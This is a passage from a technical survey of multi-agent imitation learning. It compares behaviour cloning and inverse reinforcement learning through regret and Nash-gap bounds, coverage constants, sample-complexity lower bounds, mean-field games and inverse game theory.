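In the last two rows, sending player 1 to B is harmless as long as player 2 guards there, but the critic penalises it heavily because it changes which states the obedient pair visits for the rest of the episode. Leaving B open has no visible consequences while player 1 waits. A learner limited to these two imperfect policies would therefore choose the exploitable one, which leaves B open, if it minimised moment-matching error. The two policies have equal cloning error, so minimising that would favour neither. In the earlier choice between a dead end and a slow lane, comparing rewards favoured the better policy because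 the more harmful mistake was visible in obedient play.

Tang and colleagues conclude that practice in the environment is not enough to achieve a small regret gap efficiently. Removing 1/β requires a training loss that gives more weight to states a deviator visits more often.

### How small the coverage constant can be

In the A/B game, the same cloning error of 0.001 allows very different amounts of regret depending on how often episodes start in B:

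| Share of episodes starting in B (β) | Learner opens in B | Regret | εuH/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% of steps | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1% of steps | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10% of steps | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100% of steps | 99 | 100 |

In the last row, the learner has never learned to guard at all, and its average error is still only 0.001.

Long games can make β far smaller than this. Suppose the expert sends a convoy left or right with equal probability at each of 20 junctions, and no two routes meet again. Each final road then appears in about one episode in a million. Averaged over the 20 steps, its share of state visits is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and with u = 1 the general bound is informative only for cloning errors below half that share. β shrinks faster when there are more joint actions. If the expert chose uniformly among nine at each junction, seven junctions would make every final road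 rarer than one in a million. Tang and colleagues call their guarantee relatively weak because 1/β can grow exponentially with the horizon.

Even a deterministic expert can visit a state too rarely, as a discounted game by Bergerault and colleagues shows. The expert must pass through a long chain of states before reaching the one where the learner is exploitable. With γ = 0.99 and a permitted error of 0.001 (measured as the full sum of absolute differences), their formula gives a chain of 1,215 states. Discounting then reduces the exploitable state's weight to at most 0.0005, so a learner that is always wrong in that state, but only there, stays within the permitted error. Yet one player has a best response to this learner that differs from the expert's action in every state. Perfect imitation would reproduce the expert's equilibrium because the expert visits all states, but no fixed positive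 error is small enough to prevent this problem in every game of this kind.

However, the regret can be small even when β is small, because the proof uses 1/β only as an upper bound on the ratio d_σ,φ(s)/d_E(s), which can be much lower. Rare states inflate the regret only if a deviator can seek them out. For example, if it snows on one day in 10,000, the states with snow make β 0.0001 or less, but no driver can make it snow, so deviators encounter snow no more often than the demonstrators do.

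### Equal bounds with unequal costs

Both theorems assume a policy that already has error ε. Their bounds do not depend on the demonstrations, trial runs or computing time needed to produce that policy. For a given ε, the bound for inverse reinforcement learning is the same however many rounds training takes.

The same set of demonstrations also gives the two methods different values of ε. Suppose a developer has 100 demonstrations of the A/B game with β = 0.01, and by chance three of them start in B. The expert plays "stay" in every record from A and (wait, guard) in every record from B, so a cloned model with a separate entry for each state copies the expert perfectly. A complete critic also compares how often each state occurs. B makes up 3% of all steps in the demonstrations, but only about 1% in practice runs where the learner always stays in A. The learner can therefore reduce its measured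 error by occasionally sending player 1 to B, which the expert never does. This does no harm while player 2 guards, but the learner is departing from the expert to match a chance feature of the sample.

Chance in sampling can also favour the critic, as it did when the critic filled a gap in the records that cloning could not. The shared order εuH/β describes only the worst policy that each error permits, so it does not determine which method a developer with a given budget should use.

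## How many demonstrations are needed, and whether another offline method can beat cloning

To use the regret bounds, a developer has to know how small the error ε can be made with the available logs. Viano and colleagues point out that the analysis by Tang and colleagues includes no formal guarantee on the number of demonstrations needed.

The same ε, and so the same regret bound, can require very different amounts of data. Suppose the demonstrations visit 100 states equally often, and a player has two actions in each. Cloning copies the recorded frequencies and tosses a fair coin in any state missing from the records. If the expert always picks the same action in a given state, one record of that state is enough, and the average cloning error falls to 0.001 after about 620 recorded decisions. If the expert tosses a fair coin in every state, the recorded frequencies fluctuate around one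 half, and reaching the same error takes about 16 million recorded decisions.

In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut and colleagues work out how many demonstrations cloning needs in two-player zero-sum games when the expert plays a Nash equilibrium. They also replace β with a quantity that ignores rare states unless a deviating player can seek them out.

### Rare states and the deviators who seek them

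Let one player deviate while the other follows the expert, and write d_dev(s) for the probability that the game is in state s at a given step. The demonstrations contain s at that step with probability d_E(s). A concentrability coefficient is the largest value of

d_dev(s) / d_E(s)

over all states, all steps and some set of deviators, ignoring states where both probabilities are zero. A coefficient of 50 means that some deviator reaches some state 50 times as often as the demonstrations do.

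The coefficient at the expert's equilibrium, C(σ_E), counts only deviators who play a best response to the expert. C_max also counts deviators who play a best response to any other policy the opponent might have, including every flawed copy of the expert that a learner could produce. In both cases, d_dev(s) describes where the deviator would go against the expert. If β is a lower bound on d_E(s) at every step, then

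C(σ_E) ≤ C_max ≤ 1/β

because C_max covers a larger set of deviators and no probability exceeds 1. Variants of the A/B game show how far apart the three numbers can be. In all of them the expert recommends "stay" in A and protects player 2 in B.

| Variant of the A/B game | C(σ_E) | C_max | 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of episodes start in B, and player 1 can also go there for free | 100 | 100 | 100 |
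| 1% of episodes start in B, and player 1 pays a fee for each step there | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% of episodes start in B, and nobody can go there from A | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| All episodes start in A, and player 1 pays a fee for each step in B | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| All episodes start in A, and the game moves to B only if both players choose "go" | 1 | 1 | ∞ |

With the fee, a player gains by going to B only against a learner who leaves B open, so C_max includes this deviation and C(σ_E) does not. The last variant violates the coverage assumption of Tang and colleagues because no demonstration contains B. Cloning still has no regret there after one demonstration, because the learner has copied "stay" for both players and a single deviator cannot enter B.

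C_max is harder to estimate than β. A developer can count how often each state occurs in the logs, but d_dev(s) depends on what the expert would do after a deviation, which the logs may not show. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut and colleagues report that C_max is hard to calculate even on a three-by-three grid with two players.

### From recorded actions to a Nash gap

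The guarantee for cloning uses the summed form of the Nash gap. Because the expert is an equilibrium, each player's part of the gap is at most the value gap under that player's best deviation. We take player 1 as the deviator.

To bound this value gap, imagine again a series of episodes that differ in when player 2 switches between the expert's policy and the learner's. This time player 2 follows the expert first and the learner afterwards. Neighbouring episodes differ only in player 2's choice at one step. The states at that step come from a deviator playing against the expert, which is what d_dev(s) describes. However, the learner controls player 2 for the rest of the episode, so the group's ability to recover under the expert doesn't limit the damage. One wrong choice can cost up to 2H, and

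value gap under the deviation ≤ 2H Σ_h Σ_s d_dev(s) TV(s)

where TV(s) compares the expert's and the learner's choices for player 2 at step h. Replacing d_dev(s) with C_max d_E(s) turns the inner sum into C_max times the cloning error for player 2 at that step.

The last step estimates that error from N demonstrations. State s occurs in about N d_E(s) of them, and estimating probabilities for A actions from n records leaves an error of order √(A/n). Apart from constants and logarithms, the average error is therefore

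Σ_s d_E(s) √( A / (N d_E(s)) ) = √(A/N) Σ_s √d_E(s) ≤ √(SA/N)

where S is the number of states. The inequality holds because S square roots of probabilities that add up to 1 have a sum of at most √S. Adding the errors over H steps gives a Nash gap of order

H² C_max √(SA/N)

In the discounted version that Freihaut and colleagues prove, 1/(1 − γ)² takes the place of H². To bring the gap down to ε, cloning needs about

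N = H⁴ S A C_max² / ε²

demonstrations. Halving ε quadruples this number, and doubling the length of the episode multiplies it by 16. A is the number of actions of the player who has more of them, because independent players allow cloning to learn each policy separately. For a mediator who coordinates the players' choices, the same estimate would need the number of joint actions.

In the proof by Tang and colleagues, the learner acts first and the expert then takes over. This order gives the smaller loss of u per mistake, but it requires coverage of every state the learner's errors might lead to. The proof by Freihaut and colleagues requires coverage only of the states a deviator reaches against the expert, but it has an extra factor of H when u is small.

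### A hidden game of matching pennies

A guarantee for cloning leaves open whether a better offline method exists. Freihaut and colleagues answer this with two games that share three states, s_1, s_2 and s_3. Play starts in s_1, where player 2 alone chooses the next state. In s_2, both players receive 0. In s_3, they play a version of matching pennies, in which player 1 wants the two choices to match and player 2 wants them to differ. Player 1's rewards in s_3 are as follows, and player 2 receives the opposite:

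| | Player 2 plays action 1 | Player 2 plays action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays action 1 | 1 + Δ | −1 |
| Player 1 plays action 2 | −1 | 1 |

Δ is 2ε in one game and ε in the other. In equilibrium, each player chooses action 1 with probability 2/(4 + Δ), and player 1 earns Δ/(4 + Δ) on average. Player 2 would lose that amount by going to s_3 but can get 0 in s_2, so the expert always chooses s_2.

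Going to s_3 is therefore irrational against the expert, but it can be rational against a learner who mixes actions in slightly the wrong proportions. For example, if player 1 chooses action 1 too often, player 2 can respond with action 2.

The published payoffs need a small correction for this to work. Without it, a learner who tosses a fair coin for player 1 in s_3 earns at least 0 on average, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can already get 0 in s_2, so tossing the coin would be safe in both games without any data. The correction subtracts slightly less than Δ/(4 + Δ) from player 1's rewards in s_3 and adds the same amount to player 2's. The expert's mixture stays the same and still earns player 1 slightly more than 0, but any noticeable departure from it now lets player 2 earn more than 0.

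With ε = 0.1, the expert chooses action 1 in 47.6% of visits in the first game and 48.8% in the second. A learner who uses the second game's mixture in the first loses about 0.023 per visit. A compromise between the two mixtures still loses about 0.012 in at least one of the games.

To do better, the learner has to distinguish 47.6% from 48.8% by watching the expert. After n recorded actions, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which equals the difference between the two mixtures when n is about 1,850. Each visit to s_3 records two actions, one by each player, so this takes about 930 visits. The difference between the mixtures is roughly ε/8, so the number of visits needed grows like 1/ε².

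The expert never chooses s_3, so ordinary demonstrations of this game contain no visits to it and C_max is infinite. To cover the finite case, the theorem assumes that demonstrations include s_3 with some probability ρ and show what the expert does there. This could happen if chance sometimes sent player 2 to s_3 despite its choice. A deviator can enter s_3 every time, so C_max = 1/ρ, and only about N/C_max of N demonstrations contain s_3. The published proof treats C_max as the number of visits, but it is the average number of demonstrations per visit. With C_max = 50 and ε = 0.1, the 930 visits require about 46,000 demonstrations.

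In general, every non-interactive algorithm needs at least on the order of

C_max / ε²

demonstrations in one of these games to reach a Nash gap of order ε. Since cloning's own requirement also grows like 1/ε², Freihaut and colleagues call it rate-optimal.

When C_max is infinite, the learner has no visits to learn from and ε no longer needs to be small. Freihaut and colleagues set ε to 1/4 and let the players repeat the hidden game for H − 1 steps. The Nash gap is then at least (H − 1)/60, even though C(σ_E) is finite. With the corrected payoffs, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, a learner loses about 0.02 per step in at least one of the two games, so the constant 1/60 still holds.

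### Why a critic and a simulator cannot improve the rate

Inverse reinforcement learning on fixed demonstrations is a non-interactive algorithm, so the lower bound applies to it. The paper treats the transitions as unknown, which might seem to leave an opening for a learner with a simulator. But the proof does not depend on that assumption. The probability of a demonstration is the probability of its first state times

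σ_E(a_h | s_h) · T(s_(h+1) | s_h, a_h)

for each step h. In both games, player 2's first action leads to s_2 and its second leads to s_3, so the transition factors are identical. The expert can also act identically in s_1 and s_2. When the learner compares how well the two games explain its records, everything cancels except the expert's actions in s_3. As in the A/B game, a simulator cannot supply those.

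In s_3, a complete critic can push the learner towards the recorded mixture, which cloning copies directly. If sampling noise has shifted that mixture from 47.6% to 48.8%, both methods reproduce the error.

A much smaller reward class wouldn't solve the problem either. If the developer knew that the true rewards were those of one of the two games, the critic would have only two candidates per player, but the evidence for choosing between them would be the same. A method that infers a reward and computes an equilibrium from it has the same problem. Its policy would be an exact equilibrium of one of the games, but with too few visits to s_3, it would often be the wrong game. If the developer also knew Δ, they could compute the equilibrium without any demonstrations.

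The lower bound concerns the worse of the two games, so inverse reinforcement learning may still need less data than cloning in a particular road network. The bound rules out a guarantee that, in all games, the data needed grows more slowly than 1/ε² as the required accuracy increases.

### Where another offline method could still do better

The published bounds differ by a factor of H⁴ S A C_max. Part of this difference comes from the proof for cloning, not from cloning itself. That proof averages the error over the expert's states and only then multiplies by C_max. Averaging directly over the deviator's states gives a smaller bound:

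Σ_s d_dev(s) √( A / (N d_E(s)) ) ≤ √(C_max A/N) Σ_s √d_dev(s) ≤ √(C_max S A/N)

The first inequality writes d_dev(s) as a product of two square roots and uses d_dev(s)/d_E(s) ≤ C_max. Cloning therefore needs about H⁴ S A C_max/ε² demonstrations. No offline method can improve on its dependence on ε or C_max in the worst case.

The factor S is also unavoidable. We can replace s_3 with K hidden states, each with its own version of matching pennies, and have chance pick one whenever player 2 leaves for the hidden part of the game. Each state then appears in only N/(K C_max) demonstrations, but the learner needs about 1/ε² visits to each. So the lower bound rises to K C_max/ε², and K can be almost as large as S.

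The remaining factors are the horizon and the number of actions. The H⁴ is the square of an H² in the Nash gap, where one factor of H comes from adding up errors over the steps and the other from the value lost to each mistake. In a game where the group recovers quickly and the expert visits every state, Tang and colleagues' argument replaces H² with uH. With the same averaging over the deviator's states, this means about u²H²SA/(βε²) demonstrations are needed.

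Knowing the transitions might help too. Freihaut and colleagues report that for a single agent, the Mimic-MD method uses known transitions to reduce the required demonstrations by a factor of √H. They expect no significant improvement of this kind over cloning with several agents, but the theorem they cite covers only games in which C_max is infinite. When C_max is finite, a learner with a simulator could still reduce the required demonstrations by some factors of H or A. Freihaut and colleagues list the best possible dependence on H, S and A as an open question.

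The argument about mixtures also doesn't apply to experts who never randomise. To test cloning, Freihaut and colleagues use a simpler game in s_3, where player 1 earns 1 by always choosing its first action and payoffs go as low as −12. A learner that has never seen s_3 tosses a coin there and loses 5.5 on average when player 2 exploits it. It learns the right action from a single visit, and the first visit takes C_max demonstrations on average.

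For any deterministic expert, cloning errs only in states missing from the demonstrations. The expert's probability of being in such a state at a given step is at most of order S/N on average. A deviator can raise this by a factor of C_max, so the expected Nash gap is at most of order H² S C_max/N, and the required number of demonstrations grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Here too, no offline method can improve this dependence on ε, because even a single agent must incur a loss of order H/N in the two-state problem of Foster and colleagues.

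The table gives the orders, omitting constants and logarithms, for a game with H = 10, S = 20, A = 4, C_max = 50 and ε = 0.1.

| Result | Order of the number of demonstrations | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, published guarantee | H⁴ S A C_max² / ε² | 200 billion |
| Cloning, averaged over the deviator's states | H⁴ S A C_max / ε² | 4 billion |
| Any offline method, one hidden state | C_max / ε² | 5,000 |
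| Any offline method, about S hidden states | S C_max / ε² | 100,000 |
| Cloning, deterministic expert | H² S C_max / ε | 1 million |

For randomised experts, the figures of 100,000 and 4 billion still differ by a factor of H⁴A. Inverse reinforcement learning could beat cloning within that range, but current theory doesn't establish whether it does.

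## Games in which a small imitation error guarantees small regret

The lower bounds for offline imitation come from games constructed to make it fail. In those games, a deviating agent can reach states that the demonstrations rarely or never contain, and its payoff there depends on how the other agents respond. In some games that lack one of these features, behaviour cloning alone can be enough to keep regret small.

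### When the expert's policy is best whatever the others do

Bergerault and colleagues consider experts in a dominant strategy equilibrium, where each player's policy is a best response to every policy the others might have, not only to their expert policies. In the two-van game, for example, the main road is dominant because if the other van takes the side road, both vans end up in the dead end whichever road the first van takes.

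Let π be the learner's product policy and π^E the expert's. Because π_i^E is a best response to the learner's other players too, we know the best deviation, and

NashGap(π) = max_i { [ J_i(π_i^E, π_−i) − J_i(π^E) ] + [ J_i(π^E) − J_i(π) ] }

Each bracket compares the expert with another policy, so we can use the performance difference lemma to average the differences in actions over the states the expert visits, which are the states cloning learns from. With discounting, each bracket is at most 1/(1 − γ)² times the average difference between the two joint policies.

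Here the cloning error ε is the largest error of any single player, measured as the full sum of absolute differences, so it is twice the total variation distance. In the left bracket n − 1 players differ from the expert, and in the right bracket all n do. This gives

NashGap(π) ≤ (2n − 1)ε/(1 − γ)² ≤ 2nε/(1 − γ)²

The bound contains no coverage constant. If the cloning error is zero, the Nash gap is also zero, even if the learner's recommendations for unseen states are arbitrary. This is because a player who wants to deviate can do no better than follow the expert's policy, which keeps everyone on the expert's path.

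Dominance is a strong condition in games with many states. Defecting is dominant in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if the players can't react to the past. If the state records the last joint action, a player may face an opponent who cooperates at first and then copies that player's last move. Against such an opponent, with the payoffs used earlier, always cooperating earns more than always defecting whenever γ is above 1/2. A dominant strategy for only one player is also not enough. In the A/B game, guarding is dominant for player 2, but player 1 does better by leaving A when B is open.

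Inverse reinforcement learning improves the right bracket, the ordinary value gap, but may not improve the left one. In one game, play starts in state A, where player 2 can stay or move to state X. In X, player 1 can take one point from player 2 and remain in X, or return the game to A without taking a point. Player 1's dominant action is to take the point, and player 2's is to stay in A.

Suppose the learner lets player 2 slip in 0.1% of steps in A and sends player 1 straight back from X. Training against a critic favours this return, because the expert is never in X. Over 100 steps, the moment-matching error is about 0.004 and nobody loses by obeying. But player 1 can earn about 4.8 points on average by staying in X and continuing to take. This gain is twelve times H ε_IRL, and for small errors it grows with H². In the two-van game, nobody can return from the dead end, so reducing the moment-matching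 error did reduce the regret.

### How far a best response can move

Most equilibria are not dominant, so a player's best response changes when the others make mistakes. Bergerault and colleagues measure this change with a function δ. If the other players' joint policy differs from the expert's by at most ε, averaged over the expert's states, then every best response of player i differs from the expert policy π_i^E by at most δ(ε), averaged over the same states. Each difference is the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, so δ is at most 2.

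The proof for dominant strategies still works if a best response replaces π_i^E in the left bracket. This adds δ to the difference and gives

NashGap(π) ≤ (2nε + δ(ε))/(1 − γ)²

With more than two players, the argument of δ should be (n − 1)ε, because the errors of n − 1 players can add up. The definition is also stricter than the proof requires. All best responses earn the same, so only one of them needs to be close to the expert. With this weaker definition, dominance gives δ = 0 even if a player has several equally good policies.

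The function δ can jump as soon as the error is positive, as in the earlier discounted game with a long chain of states. A wrong action by player 2 in the last state changes player 1's reward there from −1 to 1, so player 1 wants to reach that state instead of avoiding it. Bergerault and colleagues conclude that no δ below 2 holds for all games in which perfect imitation guarantees a Nash gap of zero.

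Regret can be small even when the best response jumps. In matching pennies, suppose player 1 copies the expert exactly, and player 2 plays its first action with probability 0.501 instead of 0.5. Player 1's best response jumps from a fair coin to always matching that action, a distance of 1. Player 1 gains 0.002 per step by switching, or 0.02 in total with γ = 0.9. The bound is about 101, five times the largest possible gap. The best response often jumps like this at equilibria in which players randomise, because each player is indifferent between several actions and a small error makes some better than others.

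Best responses change more smoothly if players value randomness for its own sake. If player 1 receives a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy of its choices, its best response in the example is to play the first action with probability 0.51, which is only 0.02 away from the expert's policy.

Bergerault and colleagues tested this effect in a two-player game of tag on a 2×3 grid, with γ = 0.8. They calculated the equilibrium for a given entropy bonus, added noise to mimic cloning errors, and then found each player's best response to the result. With the bonus fixed, δ and the Nash gap tended to rise together as the cloning error grew. A larger bonus tended to lower δ, both for large errors and for errors around 0.01. They caution that this need not lower the Nash gap in a particular game.

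The bonus also has to describe what the agents really want. A developer can add an entropy bonus to the training of an inverse reinforcement learner, but this makes only the learned policy more random. A driver who cares only about travel time will still switch to the fastest road. Matching rewards can reduce the value-gap part of the bound, but it doesn't affect how sharply agents respond to mistakes.

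### What the hardness result means for checking a policy

Bergerault and colleagues also study the smallest Nash gap possible for a given imitation error, taking the minimum over all policies whose occupancy measure differs from that of some Nash equilibrium by exactly ε. Computing this minimum is PPAD-hard, even if the game is fully known and has only two players who each make one choice.

PPAD is a class of search problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game. Researchers believe that its hardest problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. The proof shows that a fast program for computing the smallest gap could be used to find approximate equilibria. The procedure replaces one action's payoffs with a very low number and runs the program again. If the smallest gap rises, the equilibrium requires that action; otherwise the action can stay excluded. After every action has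 been tested, the remaining actions are the ones some approximate equilibrium uses, and linear programming finds their probabilities.

A developer usually has one learned policy to check, which avoids the search over all policies and equilibria that makes the general problem hard. With the other players' policies fixed, standard single-agent methods find each player's best response efficiently, as in the tag experiment. With a mediator, the same methods work if the state includes the agent's own recommendation.

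A developer cannot certify an imitated policy because the rewards are unknown. Knowing the smallest possible gap would not help, because certification requires an upper bound on the gap of that particular policy. The theorem is about the matching error itself, so switching from behaviour cloning to inverse reinforcement learning does not avoid it.

### Features shared between states

In the linear Markov games of Viano and colleagues, a vector φ(s, a_i) holds the d features of a state and action, and player i's expected reward and next-state probabilities against the expert are weighted sums of them. Cloning then fits policies of the form

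π_i(a_i | s) ∝ exp( η φ(s, a_i) · θ )

where η is a fixed constant. The weights θ can differ between steps, but all states at a given step share them, so a record from one junction also changes the recommendation at junctions with overlapping features.

To measure how well the demonstrations cover a deviator's features, let φ_dev be the deviator's average feature vector at a given step. Let Λ be the average of φφᵀ over the expert's play at that step, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The feature-level concentrability coefficient is

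C_φ = max √( φ_devᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ_dev )

where the maximum runs over players, steps and best responses to any policy the model can express. It is large if a deviator's features point in a direction that is rare in the demonstrations.

For example, suppose there are ten kinds of junction. A driver's choice affects rewards and transitions only through the kind of junction that comes next, and the particular junction of that kind is random. Each feature vector then has a 1 for the next kind and 0 elsewhere. If the expert heads for one kind 10% of the time and a deviator always does, then φ_devᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ_dev is 1/0.1 = 10 and C_φ is about 3.2.

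For two players, Viano and colleagues prove that cloning reaches a Nash gap of ε with about

H⁵ C_φ² d B² / ε²

demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the size of the unknown weights in the linearity assumption. The model must also be able to approximate the expert's policy. The number of states doesn't appear, so a city with ten thousand junctions of the same ten kinds need not require more data than one with a hundred.

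A single constant feature gives C_φ = 1 but fits only games in which the next state always comes from the same distribution. It also limits the model to one policy, which chooses uniformly among all actions.

Better features are restricted in the same way, but less severely. If C_φ is finite without the small multiple of the identity, then φ_dev is a weighted sum of feature vectors that occur in the expert's play. Next-state probabilities are linear in the features, so the deviator's next-state probabilities are the same weighted sum of those in the expert's play. A state that the expert never reaches at that step has probability zero in every term, so the deviator never reaches it either.

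The theorem therefore helps with states that are rare or missing from the logs by chance, but not with states the expert would never visit. In the A/B game, "go" leads to B but no demonstrated action does, so C_φ is infinite for any features that describe the transitions correctly. A learner might still guess the right action in B from a similar state, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

In an experiment by Viano and colleagues, whether a cloned policy could be exploited depended on its features. Two players raced to a goal on a 3×3 grid, and cloning learned from an equilibrium. With a separate feature for each state and action, the cloned policy fitted the data perfectly but remained exploitable. It was also exploitable with a set of 80 features for directions and distances to the opponent and the goal. A linear network with 262 parameters reduced the Nash gap to zero.

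Viano and colleagues take this as a sign that C_φ is small for the network, but they cannot calculate C_φ in advance. The failure with separate features suggests that deviators reach states the expert never visits. If so, the network probably succeeded because it extrapolated well, which the theorem does not cover.

Inverse reinforcement learning has no clear advantage here. Repeated rock-paper-scissors satisfies the assumptions even with one constant feature, since there is only one state and every move earns 0 on average against the expert. The cloned policy is uniform and has no regret. A critic that can use only this feature gives every policy the same score, so it cannot distinguish a learner that always plays rock from the expert. A critic with richer features could reduce the value gap, but in a two-player zero-sum game the players' value gaps cancel when their regrets are added, and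 only the deviators' part remains.

### Large populations that do not react to one deviator

Mean-field games model a very large population of identical agents. Each agent's reward, and sometimes its next state, depends on its own state and action and on the population's distribution over states. One agent is too small to change that distribution. For example, a driver who leaves the recommended route meets the same traffic, and nobody's recommendation changes. The deviator's gain therefore doesn't depend on what the learner would recommend in states that only a deviator reaches.

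Write J(π, d) for the return of an agent with policy π in a population whose distribution over time is d. Let d_E and d_L be the distributions when everyone follows the expert π_E or the learner π_L. If an agent deviates to π′, its gain splits into the usual three parts:

[ J(π′, d_L) − J(π′, d_E) ] + [ J(π′, d_E) − J(π_E, d_E) ] + [ J(π_E, d_E) − J(π_L, d_L) ]

The middle part is at most zero because the expert is a Nash equilibrium. The value gap under the deviation, on the left, now depends only on the difference between d_L and d_E. Anyone can observe this difference while all agents obey, so inverse reinforcement learning can reduce the value gap here.

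Suppose first that only rewards depend on the population, as when drivers dislike crowded roads but crowding doesn't slow them down. Let L_r bound how fast rewards change with the population distribution, and let r_max bound their size. If the matching error is at most ε at every step, the left part is at most L_r H ε and the right part is at most (r_max + L_r) H ε. Ramponi and colleagues obtain this bound, which is linear in H, for reward matching and a bound quadratic in H for cloning, as in the single-agent case.

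If transitions also depend on the population, with L_P bounding how fast they change, it matters whether the learner trains one agent inside the expert's population or lets the whole population follow the learned policy. The table gives the factors that multiply each method's own error in the bounds of Ramponi and colleagues.

| What depends on the population | Cloning | Matching inside the expert's population | Matching with the whole population learning |
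|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | (r_max + 2L_r)H² | (r_max + 2L_r)H | (r_max + 2L_r)H |
| Rewards and transitions | r_max H² + 2(1 + L_P)^H (r_max + L_r)/L_P² | r_max H + 2(1 + L_P)^H (r_max + L_r)/L_P | (r_max + 2L_r)H + 3L_P r_max H² |

In 2023, Ramponi and colleagues illustrated the exponential bounds with a game, though they do not claim that the bounds are tight. Everyone starts in a good state with reward 0, and there is also a bad state with reward −1 that no agent can leave. A careful agent in the good state moves to the bad state with probability L times the share of the population there, and otherwise stays put. The expert is always careful, while the learner is careless with probability α at each step.

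However, their plots show the value gap, which is the population's loss compared with the expert, rather than the gain from deviating. With H = 25, α = 0.01 and L = 0.5, the value gap is 15.6, but a deviator who is always careful gains only 0.47 because the population pulls that agent into the bad state too. Without the pull, the gap and the gain are both 2.8. A stronger pull therefore increases this population's loss but reduces what a member can gain by deviating.

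A small change to the game does produce exponential regret. Suppose an agent in the good state can also move to a shelter, where it stays for good and earns the share of the population in the bad state. Against the expert, the shelter pays 0, so nobody gains by moving there. Against the learner, an agent that moves at once gains twice the population's loss. For small errors, this is about

2α(1 + L)^H / L²

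so the exponential growth in the cloning bound is real. With L = 0.5 and α equal to one in a million, the regret is about 0.03 after 20 steps and 0.2 after 25. The three errors for the longer episode are very different:

| Error measure | Error | Regret divided by error |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.000002 | about 100,000 |
| Matching inside the expert's population | 0.00005 | about 4,000 |
| Matching with the whole population learning | 0.07 | about 3 |

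A single agent using the learned policy among experts enters the bad state only through its own mistakes. The population's growing influence on each agent appears only when the whole population uses the learned policy. Earlier adversarial methods for mean-field games kept the population fixed at the expert's, so they could not detect this effect. Ramponi and colleagues suggest replacing the reinforcement learning step with mean-field control, which chooses a policy while accounting for how the population changes with it. They leave designing a practical algorithm to future work.

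*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) extends these results to populations that face shared random shocks, such as a storm that closes several roads. Agents then need policies that respond to the current distribution of the population, and errors can also spread through this response. The cloning bound grows like (1 + L_P + L_E)^H, where L_E measures how strongly policies respond, so it can be exponential even if transitions don't depend on the population. The bound for matching remains quadratic when the whole population is learning.

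The advantage disappears if a single imitator joins a population that keeps following the expert. Lambrecht and Laurière bound the imitator's loss from cloning by r_max H² times the cloning error, without any condition on how smoothly rewards or transitions change. Their bound for reward matching generally also contains H². Their experiments included a beach where people want to be near a bar but away from crowds. Learners that observed the population were less exploitable than learners that did not, because the latter could reproduce only the expert's average action in each state, however many demonstrations they had.

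## Recovering an explicit reward and computing an equilibrium from it

The regret bounds so far apply to policies learned directly from the expert's behaviour. (Joint inverse reinforcement learning uses rewards, but only as critics.) In inverse game theory, the developer infers utilities under which the expert's behaviour is an equilibrium, and then solves the resulting game. Tang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem because its goal is to explain behaviour, not to coordinate agents. It still matters for the regret gap because the solution of a game gives a recommendation for every state, even those the expert never visited.

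### What a correct reward could add

Suppose state B of the A/B game has two doors, with a red crate behind one and a blue crate behind the other. Only one colour is valuable, and the developer doesn't know which. At each step player 2 guards one door, and player 1 can take the crate behind the other. Taking the valuable crate moves one point from player 2 to player 1. The expert keeps player 1 in A, so the demonstrations don't show which door player 2 would guard in B.

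But half of all episodes take place entirely in a third state, D, where the red crate is behind the left door and the expert always has player 2 guard that door. If blue were valuable, player 1 could gain a point at the right door in every step, and the expert would not be an equilibrium, so red must be valuable. In B the red crate is behind the right door, so a learner that solves the inferred game has player 2 guard the right door and has no regret.

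A cloned model that treats B like D would guard the left door. Player 1 could then gain H − 1 points in each episode that starts in A, which makes the regret (H − 1)/2, or 49.5 for 100 steps. The inferred preference carries over to B even though the correct action changes. Waugh and colleagues argue for learning utilities for the same reason, because a short description of an agent's goals can imply a strategy that would take an enormous amount of data to learn directly.

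The impossibility results for offline learners still hold, because they rely on games with hidden states whose rewards are unrelated to anything the expert does elsewhere. In this example, by contrast, the developer knows where the crates are in B, that only one colour is valuable, and that the expert plays an equilibrium.

### Matching regret in one-shot games

In a game with a single joint decision, a learner can match the expert's regret without choosing a reward at all. Waugh and colleagues describe each outcome for agent i by a vector of known features x_i(a), such as the length of the driver's road and whether another driver shares it. They assume that the agent's utility is w · x_i(a), where the weights w are unknown. A deviation φ changes the features by

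g_φ(a) = x_i(φ(a_i), a_−i) − x_i(a)

and the agent's average gain from deviating is w · g_φ(σ), where g_φ(σ) is the average of g_φ(a) over the joint actions that σ recommends. If a learner has the same average vector as the expert for every deviation, it therefore has the same regret for every possible w.

Suppose two drivers can take a bridge or a ring road that is 1 km longer. The expert always separates them and sends each over the bridge half of the time. The learner tosses a separate coin for each driver. For either driver, the average changes are as follows:

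| Deviation | Expert: extra km, extra sharing | Learner: extra km, extra sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the ring road when told to take the bridge | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| Take the bridge when told to take the ring road | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| Always do the opposite | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If each kilometre driven and each road shared lowers a driver's reward by 1, no driver gains by disobeying the expert, but a driver whom the learner sends to the ring road gains by taking the bridge instead. The learner's regret is 0.5.

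The developer does not need exact matching. Waugh and colleagues prove that the learner has no more regret than the expert under every w exactly when each of the learner's vectors is a weighted average of the expert's vectors (including the zero vector for obedience). If one of the learner's vectors is not such an average, some w makes the corresponding deviation more attractive than any deviation from the expert. In the example, every average of the expert's vectors has at least as much extra sharing as change in length. The learner's vector (−0.5, 0) has less, so it is not one of these averages.

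These conditions are linear in the learner's probabilities, so standard optimisation methods can handle them. Many policies usually satisfy them, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. They also extend the method to a new game with the same features, such as a changed road network. The predicted behaviour in the new game should have no more regret than the demonstrated behaviour had in the old game, for every w. If no policy achieves this, the method allows a violation ν, and the regret can exceed that of the demonstrated behaviour by at most ν times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

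### Why the calculation fails in a Markov game

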